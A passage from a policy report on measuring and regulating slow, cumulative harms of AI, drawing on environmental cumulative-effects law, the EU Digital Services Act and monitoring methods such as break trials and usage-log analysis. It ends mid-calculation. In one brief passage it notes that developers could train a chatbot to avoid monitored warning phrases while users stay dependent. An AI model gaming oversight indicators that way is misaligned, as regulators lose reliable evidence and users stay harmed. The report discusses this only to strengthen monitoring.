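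| **February 2025** | The Council issues an interim rule removing all its NEPA regulations |
| **May 2025** | The Supreme Court decides *Seven County* |
| **January 2026** | The Council makes the removal final |

Under the 2020 rules, agencies were generally supposed to ignore effects that were remote in time or place, or came at the end of a long causal chain (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Almost any slow harm fits that description. The Council reversed this in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022), which brought back direct, indirect and cumulative effects.

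The 2025 removal went much further because it covered all the Council's NEPA regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the Council had relied on a 1977 executive order for its power to bind other agencies. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. NEPA is still in force, but each agency now follows its own procedures, so two agencies might treat the same river differently. States can also keep their own rules. California's transport department (Caltrans), for instance, notes the federal repeal in its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* but has left the guidance online because it can still help with reviews under state law.

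*Seven County* concerned an 88-mile railway in rural Utah, meant mainly to carry crude oil. A lower court had ruled that the federal board approving the line should also have considered the effects of more drilling at one end and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that NEPA did not require the board to study projects separate in time or place from the railway. Three justices preferred a narrower reason, which Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen* summarises this way: agencies need not evaluate impacts they can't control.

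Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, conclude that the decision narrows the reviews agencies have to do. The facts differed from those of the river, since the dispute was about further projects the railway might encourage, not several projects harming the same fish. But SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to agencies on whether to analyse other projects at all. An agency can still add up the withdrawals from a river, but a court is now much less likely to make it do so.

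Even at its strongest, NEPA governed only what agencies had to consider, so an agency could approve a power plant even after finding that fish would die as a result.

### Plans in Europe, treaty rights in Canada

Two European Union directives require the assessment of cumulative effects. Under the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, a developer has to describe how a project's effects would accumulate with those of other existing or approved projects. This is narrower than the American definition of 1978, because the developer need not include projects that are foreseeable but not yet approved. The Strategic Environmental Assessment Directive of 2001 applies to public plans and programmes in fields such as energy, transport and land use. It requires governments to assess the cumulative effects of a plan and to monitor the significant effects of carrying it out. A government planning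 for a whole river basin can therefore compare the total demand for water with the supply before anyone applies for a permit.

Canada has required project developers to assess cumulative effects since 1995, according to *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment* by Blakley, Noble and MacLean. But its most important court judgment on cumulative effects was based on a treaty. In 1900 the ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations joined Treaty 8, which protected their right to hunt, fish and trap in what is now north-eastern British Columbia. The province could "take up" land for purposes such as mining and forestry. Over several decades it authorised oil and gas wells, logging, roads and dams across the territory.

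Earlier treaty cases had concerned a single permit or regulation. In the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Blueberry River First Nations argued that industrial projects had together breached the treaty, even though no single project had. By 2016, 73% of the area it claimed was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, and by 2018, 85% was. Moose and caribou had declined. Members testified that they had to travel further to hunt and often found nothing.

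The province argued instead that people hunted less because they had paid jobs and because the young weren't interested. Justice Burke rejected both explanations. Members had held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s too, and had hunted in the evenings and at weekends. Any young people who had lost interest had probably done so because they watched their relatives search for animals and find none. When a chief said that 80% of his family's trapline was no longer peaceful, the province replied that 20% still was. The judge answered that deciding whether rights had been infringed was not "a mathematical exercise".

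She ruled that Blueberry had to show only that its members' ability to live by hunting, fishing and trapping had been significantly diminished, not that hunting had ended. She found that "the tipping point has been reached" and that the province had breached the treaty. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) call this kind of breach "piecemeal infringement" in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*. The court barred the province from authorising further activities that would unjustifiably infringe Blueberry's rights, but suspended that order for six months so the two sides could negotiate enforceable ways to manage cumulative effects.

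The province later settled with Blueberry, and First Nations in Alberta and Ontario have brought similar claims, according to *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey*. Courts elsewhere may not follow the decision. The ruling also came late, when the province had known of Blueberry's concerns for at least a decade and less than 14% of the area was intact forest.

### A poor record

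Agencies have often done these assessments badly or not at all. The Council on Environmental Quality reported a study of 89 short environmental assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies were then preparing about 45,000 short assessments a year and only about 450 full impact statements, so most decisions received the weaker review. These figures are more than thirty years old, but later evaluations of Canadian practice are no less critical.

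In 2006, Duinker and Greig wrote that cumulative effects assessment in Canada was doing more damage than good, partly because it led people to expect that somebody was protecting the fish. They blamed the practice of assessing one project at a time. A company that wants to build a power plant wants approval at the lowest cost and has little reason to investigate other people's projects. It may also be unable to, because rivals keep their plans confidential. Research on thresholds takes more time and has a wider scope than one company can manage. Consultants therefore tend to assess the project first and add a token chapter on cumulative effects at the end.

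Duinker and Greig say that their criticisms rest on about twenty years' experience in the field, not on a systematic review. Other specialists broadly agree with them. Dubé, in *Assessing Cumulative Effects of Canadian Waters*, writes that industry-led assessments failed to track environmental change against limits. Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016), in *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, still found weak understanding and slow progress after 25 years of effort, although Duinker's involvement means this is not independent support. Blakley, in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, reviewed the international literature and found that the concept was still poorly understood in 2018.

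Duinker and Greig propose regional assessment as a remedy. A government would study a whole watershed under several possible futures and compare large projects with the results. Small projects would no longer need their own cumulative studies. Developers would share the cost when they used the government's findings. The idea is sensible, but there was little evidence at the time that governments would carry it out. Planners had drawn up a framework of this kind for the Oak Ridges Moraine, a sensitive area in southern Ontario, but nobody had put it into effect.

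### What counts against the next model

If a regulator applied the method to AI, other companies' models would count against releasing another one, whereas under Meta's "net new" criterion they make it easier. In the river example, the factory's 40% counts against the power plant because it leaves only 30% for anyone else to take.

A new chatbot may replace an old one instead of adding to its harm, so an assessor would have to measure total AI use in a school or hospital rather than just count the products on sale.

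### Who would assess it?

Federal agencies assess dams because nobody can build one without their permission. Most governments don't license AI models, so they have no equivalent point at which to demand a study. A developer that did its own study would face all the problems that Duinker and Greig describe. It would want to release the model, and it could not see its rivals' plans or how people used the rivals' products.

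The EU's AI Office is in a better position because it receives risk reports from several companies and could combine them. But those reports omit older and cheaper models, which can also cause deskilling. For some harms, a body that knows the people affected may be a better choice than one that knows the technology. The suggestions in this table are illustrative.

| Slow harm | Protected thing | Equivalent of the watershed | Possible assessor |
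|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | Voters' ability to make up their own minds | An electorate | An independent electoral commission |
| **Erosion of shared knowledge** | Original reporting on public affairs | A town, or everyone who reads a language | A media regulator |
| **Deskilling** | Enough doctors who can read scans unaided | A profession in one country | The body that licenses the profession |
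| **Gradual disempowerment** | Citizens' power to change what their government does | A country | Parliament's auditors |

The third row looks the most practical. A medical licensing body already decides what training doctors need, and it could ask hospitals about every AI tool they use, whoever made it. The first and last rows are more troubling. A government has an interest in what voters believe, so its agencies are poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot has manipulated voters. And if officials gradually stopped responding to citizens, the auditors might stop responding too.

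### Choosing what to protect

In the early 1980s, Canadian specialists faced a version of the developers' argument about scarce testing effort. Environmental studies had been trying to cover everything of value and covered little of it properly. The specialists introduced the "valued ecosystem component", a particular thing, such as a moose population, that a study should focus on. An AI assessor could similarly choose two or three things to protect, which would take much less work than testing for every imaginable slow harm.

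Cumulative effects assessment can also protect things that aren't physical. The Council's handbook includes "human communities" throughout and mentions the changing character of a neighbourhood as the government builds offices there. In *Yahey*, the court went further and protected a way of life. But Blueberry had a treaty promising to protect that way of life, and no law makes a similar promise about a student's ability to write an essay unaided. Legislators would have to decide which abilities and institutions to protect, and people would disagree about many of them. They might agree more easily on protecting local reporting than on which beliefs it should produce.

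### What replaces the river's flow?

Water use is easy to add up because a litre taken by a factory is the same as a litre taken by a town. For deskilling, the closest equivalent to water may be practice. Suppose a trainee radiologist sees 100 scans a week and needs to read at least 30 of them unaided to become competent. One company's tool then takes 40 chest X-rays out of her practice, and another's takes 35 mammograms. Either tool alone would leave her enough scans, but together they leave only 25.

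| Tools in use | Scans left for unaided practice | Enough to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| **Chest tool only** | 60 | Yes |
| **Mammogram tool only** | 65 | Yes |
| **Both** | 25 | No |

Each company could run a careful trial of its own tool and truthfully report that trainees still learned. Only the hospital, or someone who collected data from many hospitals, would see the shortage. But the example is simpler than real training. Trainees may learn something from scans they read with AI, and practice on mammograms may not make up for missing practice on chest X-rays.

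Effects on opinions are even less like withdrawals of water, because the effects of two chatbots that lean towards opposite parties may partly cancel out. The effects of repeated conversations may also level off, as in the earlier calculation, whereas a river keeps falling as long as people take more from it. There is no unit for measuring human influence, since even the share of decisions delegated to AI is a poor guide.

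Nobody knows the true value of the radiologist's 30 scans either. The Council would advise setting a goal instead, for example that every hospital should be able to work for a day without AI. Duinker and Greig think thresholds based on consultation might work well for social and cultural matters, though not for fish, whose needs don't depend on what people find acceptable. Deskilling is somewhere in between, because a community can decide how much risk it will accept but not how many scans a person needs to read to learn. Duinker and Greig also quote a warning that a "threshold" is often just the point at which the public becomes alarmed, and for a slow harm that point may come too late.

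A regional assessment would also be less likely to go out of date when new models arrive, because it tracks doctors rather than models. A licensing body could check every two years how much unaided practice trainees were getting and publish the results, which companies could use to design their next tools.

If trainees were five scans short, either company could update its tool to stay hidden until the trainee had read the scan. Neither would have much reason to volunteer if the change made its product slower than the other's. British Columbia had years of warnings and its own policies on cumulative effects, but the court still had to order it to negotiate enforceable limits. A licensing body that could only publish its findings might report the same shortage of practice every two years.

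## Systemic-risk assessments under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the companies behind the largest online services to look for harm to the public at least once a year and take steps to reduce it. The European Commission can publish what it learns about these services, and it can fine companies that do a poor job of looking for harm or reducing it. The act is the closest working precedent for assessing diffuse harms from AI, because regulators already apply it to compulsive use and other effects that build up over many visits.

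### What the largest services must do

The strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission designates each one by name, and its list includes Facebook, TikTok, Amazon's shop, Wikipedia and Google Search. The act calls the harms they must look for "systemic risks" and sorts them into four groups, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a guide to the law, summarises roughly as follows:

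- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on human rights;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, negative effects on public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

These risks may come from a service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. A company must assess them every year, and again before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them.

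The European Board for Digital Services (2026), through which national regulators and the Commission coordinate their work, describes the other duties in its second annual report. The table shows how they would apply to an imaginary video app with an endless feed.

| Article | Duty | In the video app |
|---|---|---|
| **34** | Assess systemic risks | The company investigates whether the feed leads to compulsive use |
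| **35** | Reduce them by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | It switches off autoplay for children and checks whether they stop sooner |
| **37** | Undergo an independent audit | An outside firm examines the company's compliance and recommends changes, and the company reports what it has done about them |
| **40** | Give researchers access to data | A university studies whether heavy users sleep less |
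| **42** | Publish the assessment, the measures and the audit | Anyone can read what the company found, apart from confidential details |

### How this differs from testing a model

When OpenAI tests a model for biological-weapons risk, it assesses what the model could help an attacker do after release. A company covered by the Digital Services Act has to assess how a service already in use is affecting the public, or might foreseeably affect it. The company also has to repeat the assessment the next year, when people may be using the service differently.

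The act sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum cost, and it doesn't require a harm to be sudden, irremediable or new. Companies consider how severe and how likely each risk is, but they choose their own method. X and Google, for example, consider whether people could remedy the harm, according to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026). A harm that is hard to undo gets a higher score, whereas under OpenAI's timing criterion a gradual harm that people can undo gets no threshold.

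As a result, some companies have described slow cumulative harms in their own services. TikTok's 2025 assessment, which the Board quotes, mentions content that may be fine to see occasionally but a problem to see repeatedly. The fashion retailer Zalando describes a feedback loop in which using the service makes its recommendations more personal, so customers keep seeing the same ideals of beauty, which may harm their mental well-being. Meta has to look for such harms in Instagram every year, although it leaves them out of its framework for AI models.

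The yearly assessment also covers small changes that add up, which comparing each model with the last can miss. If the video app's owner makes twenty small changes to the feed, each may be too minor to need its own assessment. But the next yearly report has to cover the service with all twenty changes included.

### The first reports

The first 19 services finished their assessments by the end of summer 2023, but the public had to wait more than a year to read them (Broughton Micova and Enstone, 2024, *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*). Publication began in late November 2024. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) describes the questions that immediately arose about the delay, the redactions and the differing formats.

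The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) nevertheless calls the first round an important step towards transparency, because major platforms had never had to assess and report on their risks in this way. That seems right, since critics can now examine how a platform reasoned about the harms it included, as well as argue about what it left out, which is usually all they can do with an AI company's framework.

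Comparing the assessments is much harder. Watolla found that Snapchat graded severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. Even within one company, the ratings can be uninformative. The table shows how Facebook rated three kinds of illegal content in 2024, on a scale where 5 is the highest risk.

| Risk on Facebook | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
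|---|---|---|
| **Child sexual abuse material** | 5 | 2 |
| **Hate speech** | 4 | 2 |
| **Infringement of intellectual property** | 2 | 2 |

The final column doesn't show which problem remains the largest. It also depends heavily on Meta's opinion of its own safeguards, which outsiders would need data to check. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024), AlgorithmWatch complained, before the first assessments came out, that independent researchers had much less information than the other parties. It asked regulators and companies to tell researchers what they had already studied, and warned that without this help the system might take many years to work well, or never do so.

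The Board is supposed to draw the assessments together. Its first annual report, in November 2025, covered topics including risks to mental health and children and the effects of generative AI. Watolla argues that it mostly summarised what companies and campaign groups had written, without examining how common each risk was or whether the remedies worked. Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE, took it more favourably. Its *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* refers to "a set of effective measures", although the Board had declined to call any of them even good practice.

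The second report, in July 2026, still names no good practices, but explains that a popular measure may not be a good one, as companies may choose it for being cheap or easy to introduce. The Board gives the example of screen-time tools, and notes that a company's mention of such a tool doesn't show that the tool works.

### Fines and preliminary findings

The Commission can ask a company for information, open an investigation and announce a preliminary finding. The company may reply to that finding. If the Commission then decides that the company has broken the law, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change.

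Some cases concern transparency or users' rights and provide little evidence of how well the act deals with systemic risks. The table separates these from cases about systemic risks.

| Date | Company | Subject | Kind of case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | TikTok and Meta | Researchers' access to data; Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and making complaints | Transparency and users' rights | Preliminary finding; Meta later made commitments about its tools |
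| **December 2025** | X | Transparency | Transparency | Fine of €120 million |
| **February 2026** | TikTok | Addictive design | Systemic risk | Preliminary finding |
| **April 2026** | Meta | Children under 13 | Systemic risk | Preliminary finding |
| **May 2026** | Temu | Assessment of the risk from illegal products | Systemic risk | Fine of €200 million |
| **July 2026** | Meta | Addictive design | Systemic risk | Preliminary finding |
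| **December 2026** | Meta | Scam advertisements | Systemic risk | Preliminary finding |

The fine on Temu, an online marketplace, was the second under the act, after one on X, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. It was the first for a poor risk assessment. The Commission compared Temu's assessment with other evidence, including customs data and a "mystery shopping" exercise in which an independent organisation bought products from the site. Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said Temu had underestimated concrete risks and lacked solid evidence.

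The Temu case is a useful precedent for AI because the Commission punished the company for the poor quality of its risk assessment, without having to show that the assessment had caused a particular injury. A regulator with the same power over AI could object to a developer's careless study of emotional dependence without first proving how many people the chatbot had harmed.

But illegal products are easier to investigate than slow harms, since an inspector can order one and test it. The cases on addictive design are closer to the dispute about AI. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) objects to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Each is harmless on a single visit, but the Commission is concerned about their effect on users' physical and mental well-being.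 Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* notes that the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok in February. The Commission has not yet confirmed these findings. If it does, it will show that it can hold a company responsible for harm that builds up through ordinary use.

### The companies' objections

Temu called its fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, in 2024, and did not reflect its current systems, according to NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*. The European Commission says it also relied on an interim assessment from 2025. It later reached a preliminary view that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate too. Still, Temu's complaint points to a real weakness, because the Commission sent the company a formal request for information in June 2024 and fined it 23 months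 later, a long time to leave a growing harm unaddressed.

X makes a more general objection in its 2024 assessment, describing many of its risks as extensions of offline problems and saying that people misuse X as they misuse other platforms. Watolla replies that this shifts responsibility from the company to its worst users. X is right that a platform doesn't cause all the hatred or falsehood found on it. But X alone decides which posts its algorithm promotes, and the act requires X to assess the effects of that design.

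Companies also dispute the evidence. The pornography site XVideos lists compulsive use among its risks but adds that researchers have declined to classify it as an addiction. An AI developer could say something similar about attachment to chatbots, since trials so far have found mostly small effects. The act partly meets this objection by covering foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a company can't ignore a plausible harm just because nobody has proved it. Weak evidence is still a good reason to choose a mild remedy.

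Meta "firmly" rejects the finding about scam advertisements and says it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Amazon and Zalando deny that the strictest rules should apply to them. Both challenged their designation in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed.

Another difficulty is that someone has to decide what counts as damage to public debate. Griffin's *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* treats the management of these risks as an arena for political power. The Board reminds companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose a remedy, but that won't settle whether a feed that favours angry posts harms democracy or gives a voice to people with good reason to be angry.

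### Does a yearly report reveal a trend?

Detecting a slow harm requires comparing one year with another, as the European Commission did with scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual reports, which suggested that Meta had failed to learn from experience. Meta could have defended any one of those reports as a first attempt or a description of a difficult year, but four in a row were harder to defend that way.

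That case shows that yearly reports can expose a persistent problem. A problem that grows slowly is harder to see, especially if companies publish only broad ratings. Suppose 2% of an app's users use it compulsively, and the share rises by a tenth each year. If the company rates anything from 1% to 5% as "moderate", the rating will stay the same for nine years while the share more than doubles to 4.7%. If the company published the percentage, readers would see 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 in the first three reports and could ask about the rise.

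Some campaign groups have asked companies to publish figures of this kind, including the results of experiments in which different users get different versions of a feature. Companies already run such experiments to improve their products. The results would also help show what is causing a percentage to rise, which can't be determined from the percentage alone.

The Board's reports don't fill the gap, because they evidently leave out harm that has already occurred. Watolla criticises the first report for covering only risks that had already materialised, but this seems to misread an awkward sentence. The Board repeats that sentence in its second report, just after distinguishing a risk of harm from harm that has occurred. For slow harms, leaving out the harm that has occurred is a more serious limitation than the one Watolla describes. The Board expects its reports to show which risks are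 most prominent from year to year, but a risk could appear in every report while the number of people harmed doubled or halved.

No one adds up the effects of several services, either. If a teenager spends an hour a night on each of three apps, each company assesses only its own hour, and none has to assess the total lost sleep. An environmental assessor would start with the teenager's sleep and count all three apps. The Board could try to combine the companies' findings, but they use so many different scales that it would have little usable data. So far, the system has mostly produced separate descriptions of each service in each year.

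Researchers' access to data may eventually help more than the reports. A university could follow the same users for several years and across several services, which no company is likely to do voluntarily. Liesenfeld, in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, explains that legislators hoped this access would produce evidence about threats to society and democracy. The Board expects such research to strengthen its later reports.

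### ChatGPT joins the list

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, alongside the platforms Reddit and Roblox. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the list (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so its first assessment is not yet due.

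ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But ChatGPT can also answer without searching the web, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of the search engine.

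Whether the act covers ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search function matters a great deal for slow harms. People are probably using search when they ask ChatGPT for the latest election news, but probably not when they tell it about a lonely evening. If the act doesn't cover chat, OpenAI could assess how ChatGPT affects newspapers and say little about the conversations most likely to make people dependent on it.

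The designation should at least improve the evidence on shared knowledge. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI will have to consider how its choice of sources affects publishers, because the act lists media pluralism among the rights at risk. AlgorithmWatch is already using the act's data-access rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to make similar data requests to OpenAI.

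The first companies' assessments took about 15 months to reach the public. If OpenAI's takes as long, it will be published in the spring of 2028 and may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

### Slow harms outside the act

The judgements in this table are rough, and the first depends partly on whether the act covers ChatGPT's chat function.

| Slow harm | Does the act cover it? | Main gap |
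|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | Yes, as a risk to elections and public debate | Answers that don't use search may fall outside |
| **Emotional dependence** | Yes, as serious harm to mental well-being | Companion apps may have too few users |
| **Erosion of shared knowledge** | Partly, as a risk to media pluralism | Each company assesses only its own service |
| **Deskilling** | Barely | None of the four groups mentions skills |
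| **Gradual disempowerment** | Barely | Employers and governments that replace people with AI are not online platforms |

The threshold of 45 million users makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from a slight political lean. It works less well for users' dependence on a service, because a small service can do a lot of damage to each user. An app with two million devoted users might cause more loneliness than a search engine with fifty million occasional ones, but its owner would not have to assess systemic risks.

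Of the harms for which there is some experimental evidence, deskilling fits the act worst. The Board mentions that compulsive use may affect people's productivity and attention span, so a company could perhaps discuss a student's fading ability to write under mental well-being. A lawyer might also argue that the loss affects the right to education. Both arguments stretch the law, and neither covers skills that people lose at work. Software that marks suspicious areas on hospital scans is neither an online platform nor a search engine, so the act would not require its maker to find out whether radiologists could still work without it.

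## Ways to measure cumulative AI harm over time

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to look for slow harms, but each company decides how to measure them. Better methods exist, and researchers, companies or regulators have begun using several of them on a small scale. The triggers in this table are illustrative.

| Method | What to measure, and how often | Who could do it | Possible trigger and action | What it would miss |
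|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trials in which people stop using AI** | Loneliness or skill before, during and some months after the break | Universities, government institutes | Users improve during the break and get worse again afterwards: the company changes the product | Harm to people who refuse to stop |
| **Staggered release** | The same outcomes every few months, in places that get a product early and late | A company with a university | Early places do worse in two surveys running: the company delays the rest of the release | Effects that spread from early places to late ones |
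| **Analysis of usage logs** | The share of users showing a warning sign, every month | Developers, with outside checks | The share rises by half from a fixed starting point: the company investigates and tells the regulator | What happens when people are not using the chatbot |
| **Tests of people working without AI** | Accuracy and speed, every six months | Employers, schools, licensing bodies | Scores fall by a set amount: people get more unaided practice | Skills that nobody tests |
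| **Tracking of incident trends** | Harm per user and in total, every quarter | A regulator | Experts declare that a harm is spreading: the regulator orders audits | Harms that nobody reports |

### Trials with a break from AI

Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. Their study is a good model for such trials, but it also shows how hard they are to run. Of the 7,900 people screened, 1,250 qualified. One requirement was being willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, and people who depend heavily on it may have been the least willing. The blocking software also checked for ChatGPT use on other devices, but it could not detect a different assistant on someone's phone. Of those who finished the two-week break, 19% had used AI during it, according to their own reports or the software's records.

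The researchers hoped that the comparison group's one-day break would stop people from guessing the desired result and keep the groups similar in size. But 26% of the comparison group left before the end, compared with 14% of the others. The result held when the researchers adjusted for this difference.

The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but loneliness fell by only about 0.1. Surveying people repeatedly helped them detect this smaller effect. In a simple comparison of two groups, detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many people, so trials of slow harms may have to be very large.

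Follow-up can also reveal effects that appear late. At the end of the break, the two groups felt equally competent and in control of their lives. Two weeks later, those who had taken the long break felt more so than the other group.

Researchers can also study harm by giving AI to people who have never used it, but Zhao and colleagues point out that fewer such people remain. A month-long trial needs a comparison with shorter use. Kirk and colleagues found that the odds of someone saying goodbye to a chatbot, a possible sign of attachment, were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. But the two groups came from separate studies, so they may have differed from the start.

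### Releasing a product in stages

A company can create a comparison group by releasing a product in some places before others. The European Commission's Code of Practice lists expanding access gradually, depending on what monitoring finds, as a possible safeguard. Choosing the order at random would make the comparison informative, but the Code doesn't ask companies to do this. If the keenest schools got an AI tutor first, their pupils might do better or worse for reasons that had nothing to do with the tutor.

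Holding back one feature may be easier than holding back a whole model. Li and colleagues suggest varying a single practice, such as how a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, while keeping everything else similar. A company could give long-term memory to half of a group of adult volunteers and wait a year before offering it to the rest. Surveys every three months would show whether the first half had become more reliant on the chatbot.

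This wouldn't work for shared knowledge, because both halves would rely on the same newspapers. A researcher would have to compare whole towns instead.

### What usage logs can show

The Oxford-led paper *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the information available after a model's release into three kinds: where companies and public bodies have installed the model, how people use the products built on it, and what harm follows. Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised statistics on use, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies disclose little overall. They describe current monitoring as largely voluntary and fragmented, and ask what incentives would improve it.

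Even published figures may be impossible to combine. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). Anthropic measures the potential for "disempowerment", which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's categories. Gomez and colleagues therefore want companies to agree on definitions first.

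Analysing conversations separately can also miss a pattern across them. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months, his many separate chats with ChatGPT contained 1,275 mentions of suicide. To detect such a pattern, a company has to link one person's conversations, but Li and colleagues warn that safety must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. As a compromise, a company could keep a monthly count of warning signs for each user who consented, delete the count after a year, and never show the conversations to researchers.

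A company that knows the warning signs can game them. If a regulator counted phrases such as "you only need me", developers could train a chatbot to avoid those phrases, but users might still become just as dependent. Outside researchers could make this harder by keeping some indicators secret and surveying users directly.

### Setting a trigger on a trend

Gomez and colleagues devised a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten cases. It worked well for sudden, severe incidents, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Psychological harm from chatbots was harder to flag because no single conversation was serious enough. The procedure flagged this harm only after grouping many conversations with a common cause.

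Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition" because it is always present at some level. A rule triggered by the harm's presence would therefore always be active, while waiting for a distinct incident might mean never acting. They propose borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud, compare their losses with a baseline, and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how common a harm is, how severe it is, or whom it affects.

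A limit on each quarter's change would improve on California's single-incident rule, but small increases could still add up because each quarter's level would become the baseline for the next. A regulator would therefore also need a limit on the total change since monitoring began.

A harm could also stop growing at a level that was already too high. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by sorting harms into six phases, much as health agencies describe an epidemic. One phase is "endemic and unmitigated", meaning that the harm remains common and nobody has reduced it much. Each phase would call for different measures, from early-warning monitoring to audits. Abraham and colleagues tested statistical models on press reports of accidents involving driverless cars, and compared those reports with the collision records that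 California requires. The models weren't reliable enough to identify the phase alone, so the researchers propose leaving the decision to a panel of experts. The panel could weigh weak evidence sensibly, but it could also put off an unwelcome decision.

The choice between total harm and harm per use also matters. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-harm incidents involving conversational AI rose between two periods, but that use rose faster, so incidents per use fell. Harm per use is useful for judging a model, but it can hide harm that comes from using a chatbot too much. If people spent twice as many hours using a chatbot and became twice as dependent, the harm per hour would not change. Regulators should therefore also look at harm per person and total harm.

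*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring modelled on drug safety, with separate baselines for different age groups. Longer sessions might be healthy for adults but a sign of dependence in teenagers. Its rule for raising the alarm is less suitable for slow harms. These mostly consist of milder incidents, and even large numbers of those would not set off the alarm, though one grave incident would.

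### Monitoring under the EU Code

Companies that sign the Code must monitor a model after release, gathering information about its abilities, tendencies or effects to judge whether the risks remain acceptable. The Code calls this "post-market monitoring" and suggests methods such as user feedback, privacy-protecting analysis of logs, regular talks with affected groups, and support for independent research. Companies must consider these methods but need not adopt any particular one.

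A company could also use the Code to set a trigger based on a trend. Before release, it must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. It could name a condition such as "signs of emotional dependence in more than 2% of weekly users for two quarters running". If that happened, the company would have to update its report. If it then found the risk unacceptable, it would have to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

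However, a company can skip the regular six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. That makes sense for weapons risks, but people can become more dependent on a chatbot that stays the same. The company must still report if it has reason to think its earlier judgement was wrong, including because people are using the model differently, but this depends on the company noticing.

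Monitoring also ends when the company retires the model, so nobody has to check a year later whether former users have recovered or carried the same habits over to its successor. Like the Code's other duties, monitoring has to cover deskilling only if the company has identified it as a systemic risk.

### A worked example with radiologists

Testing people's skills without AI is the most direct way to measure deskilling, and it requires no data from the companies. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial came close to this method by recording doctors' work before, during and after a period of using AI. The following design, with invented figures, applies the method to radiologists who use software that marks possible cancers.

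The indicator is the percentage of cancers each doctor finds with the software off. Every six months, each doctor reads 60 old scans, 20 of which show a confirmed cancer. The testers also count false alarms, since a doctor could find every cancer by marking every scan. They use a different set of scans each time and keep it secret so that hospitals can't coach doctors for the test.

A medical licensing body recruits 36 hospitals that don't yet have the software. It randomly chooses 18 to install the software immediately and compares them with the other 18, which wait two years. Patients and workload should then be similar in both groups. Differences in these made the Polish colonoscopy study hard to interpret.

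**Sample size.** Suppose doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the body wants an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. The usual formula gives the number of doctors needed in each group:

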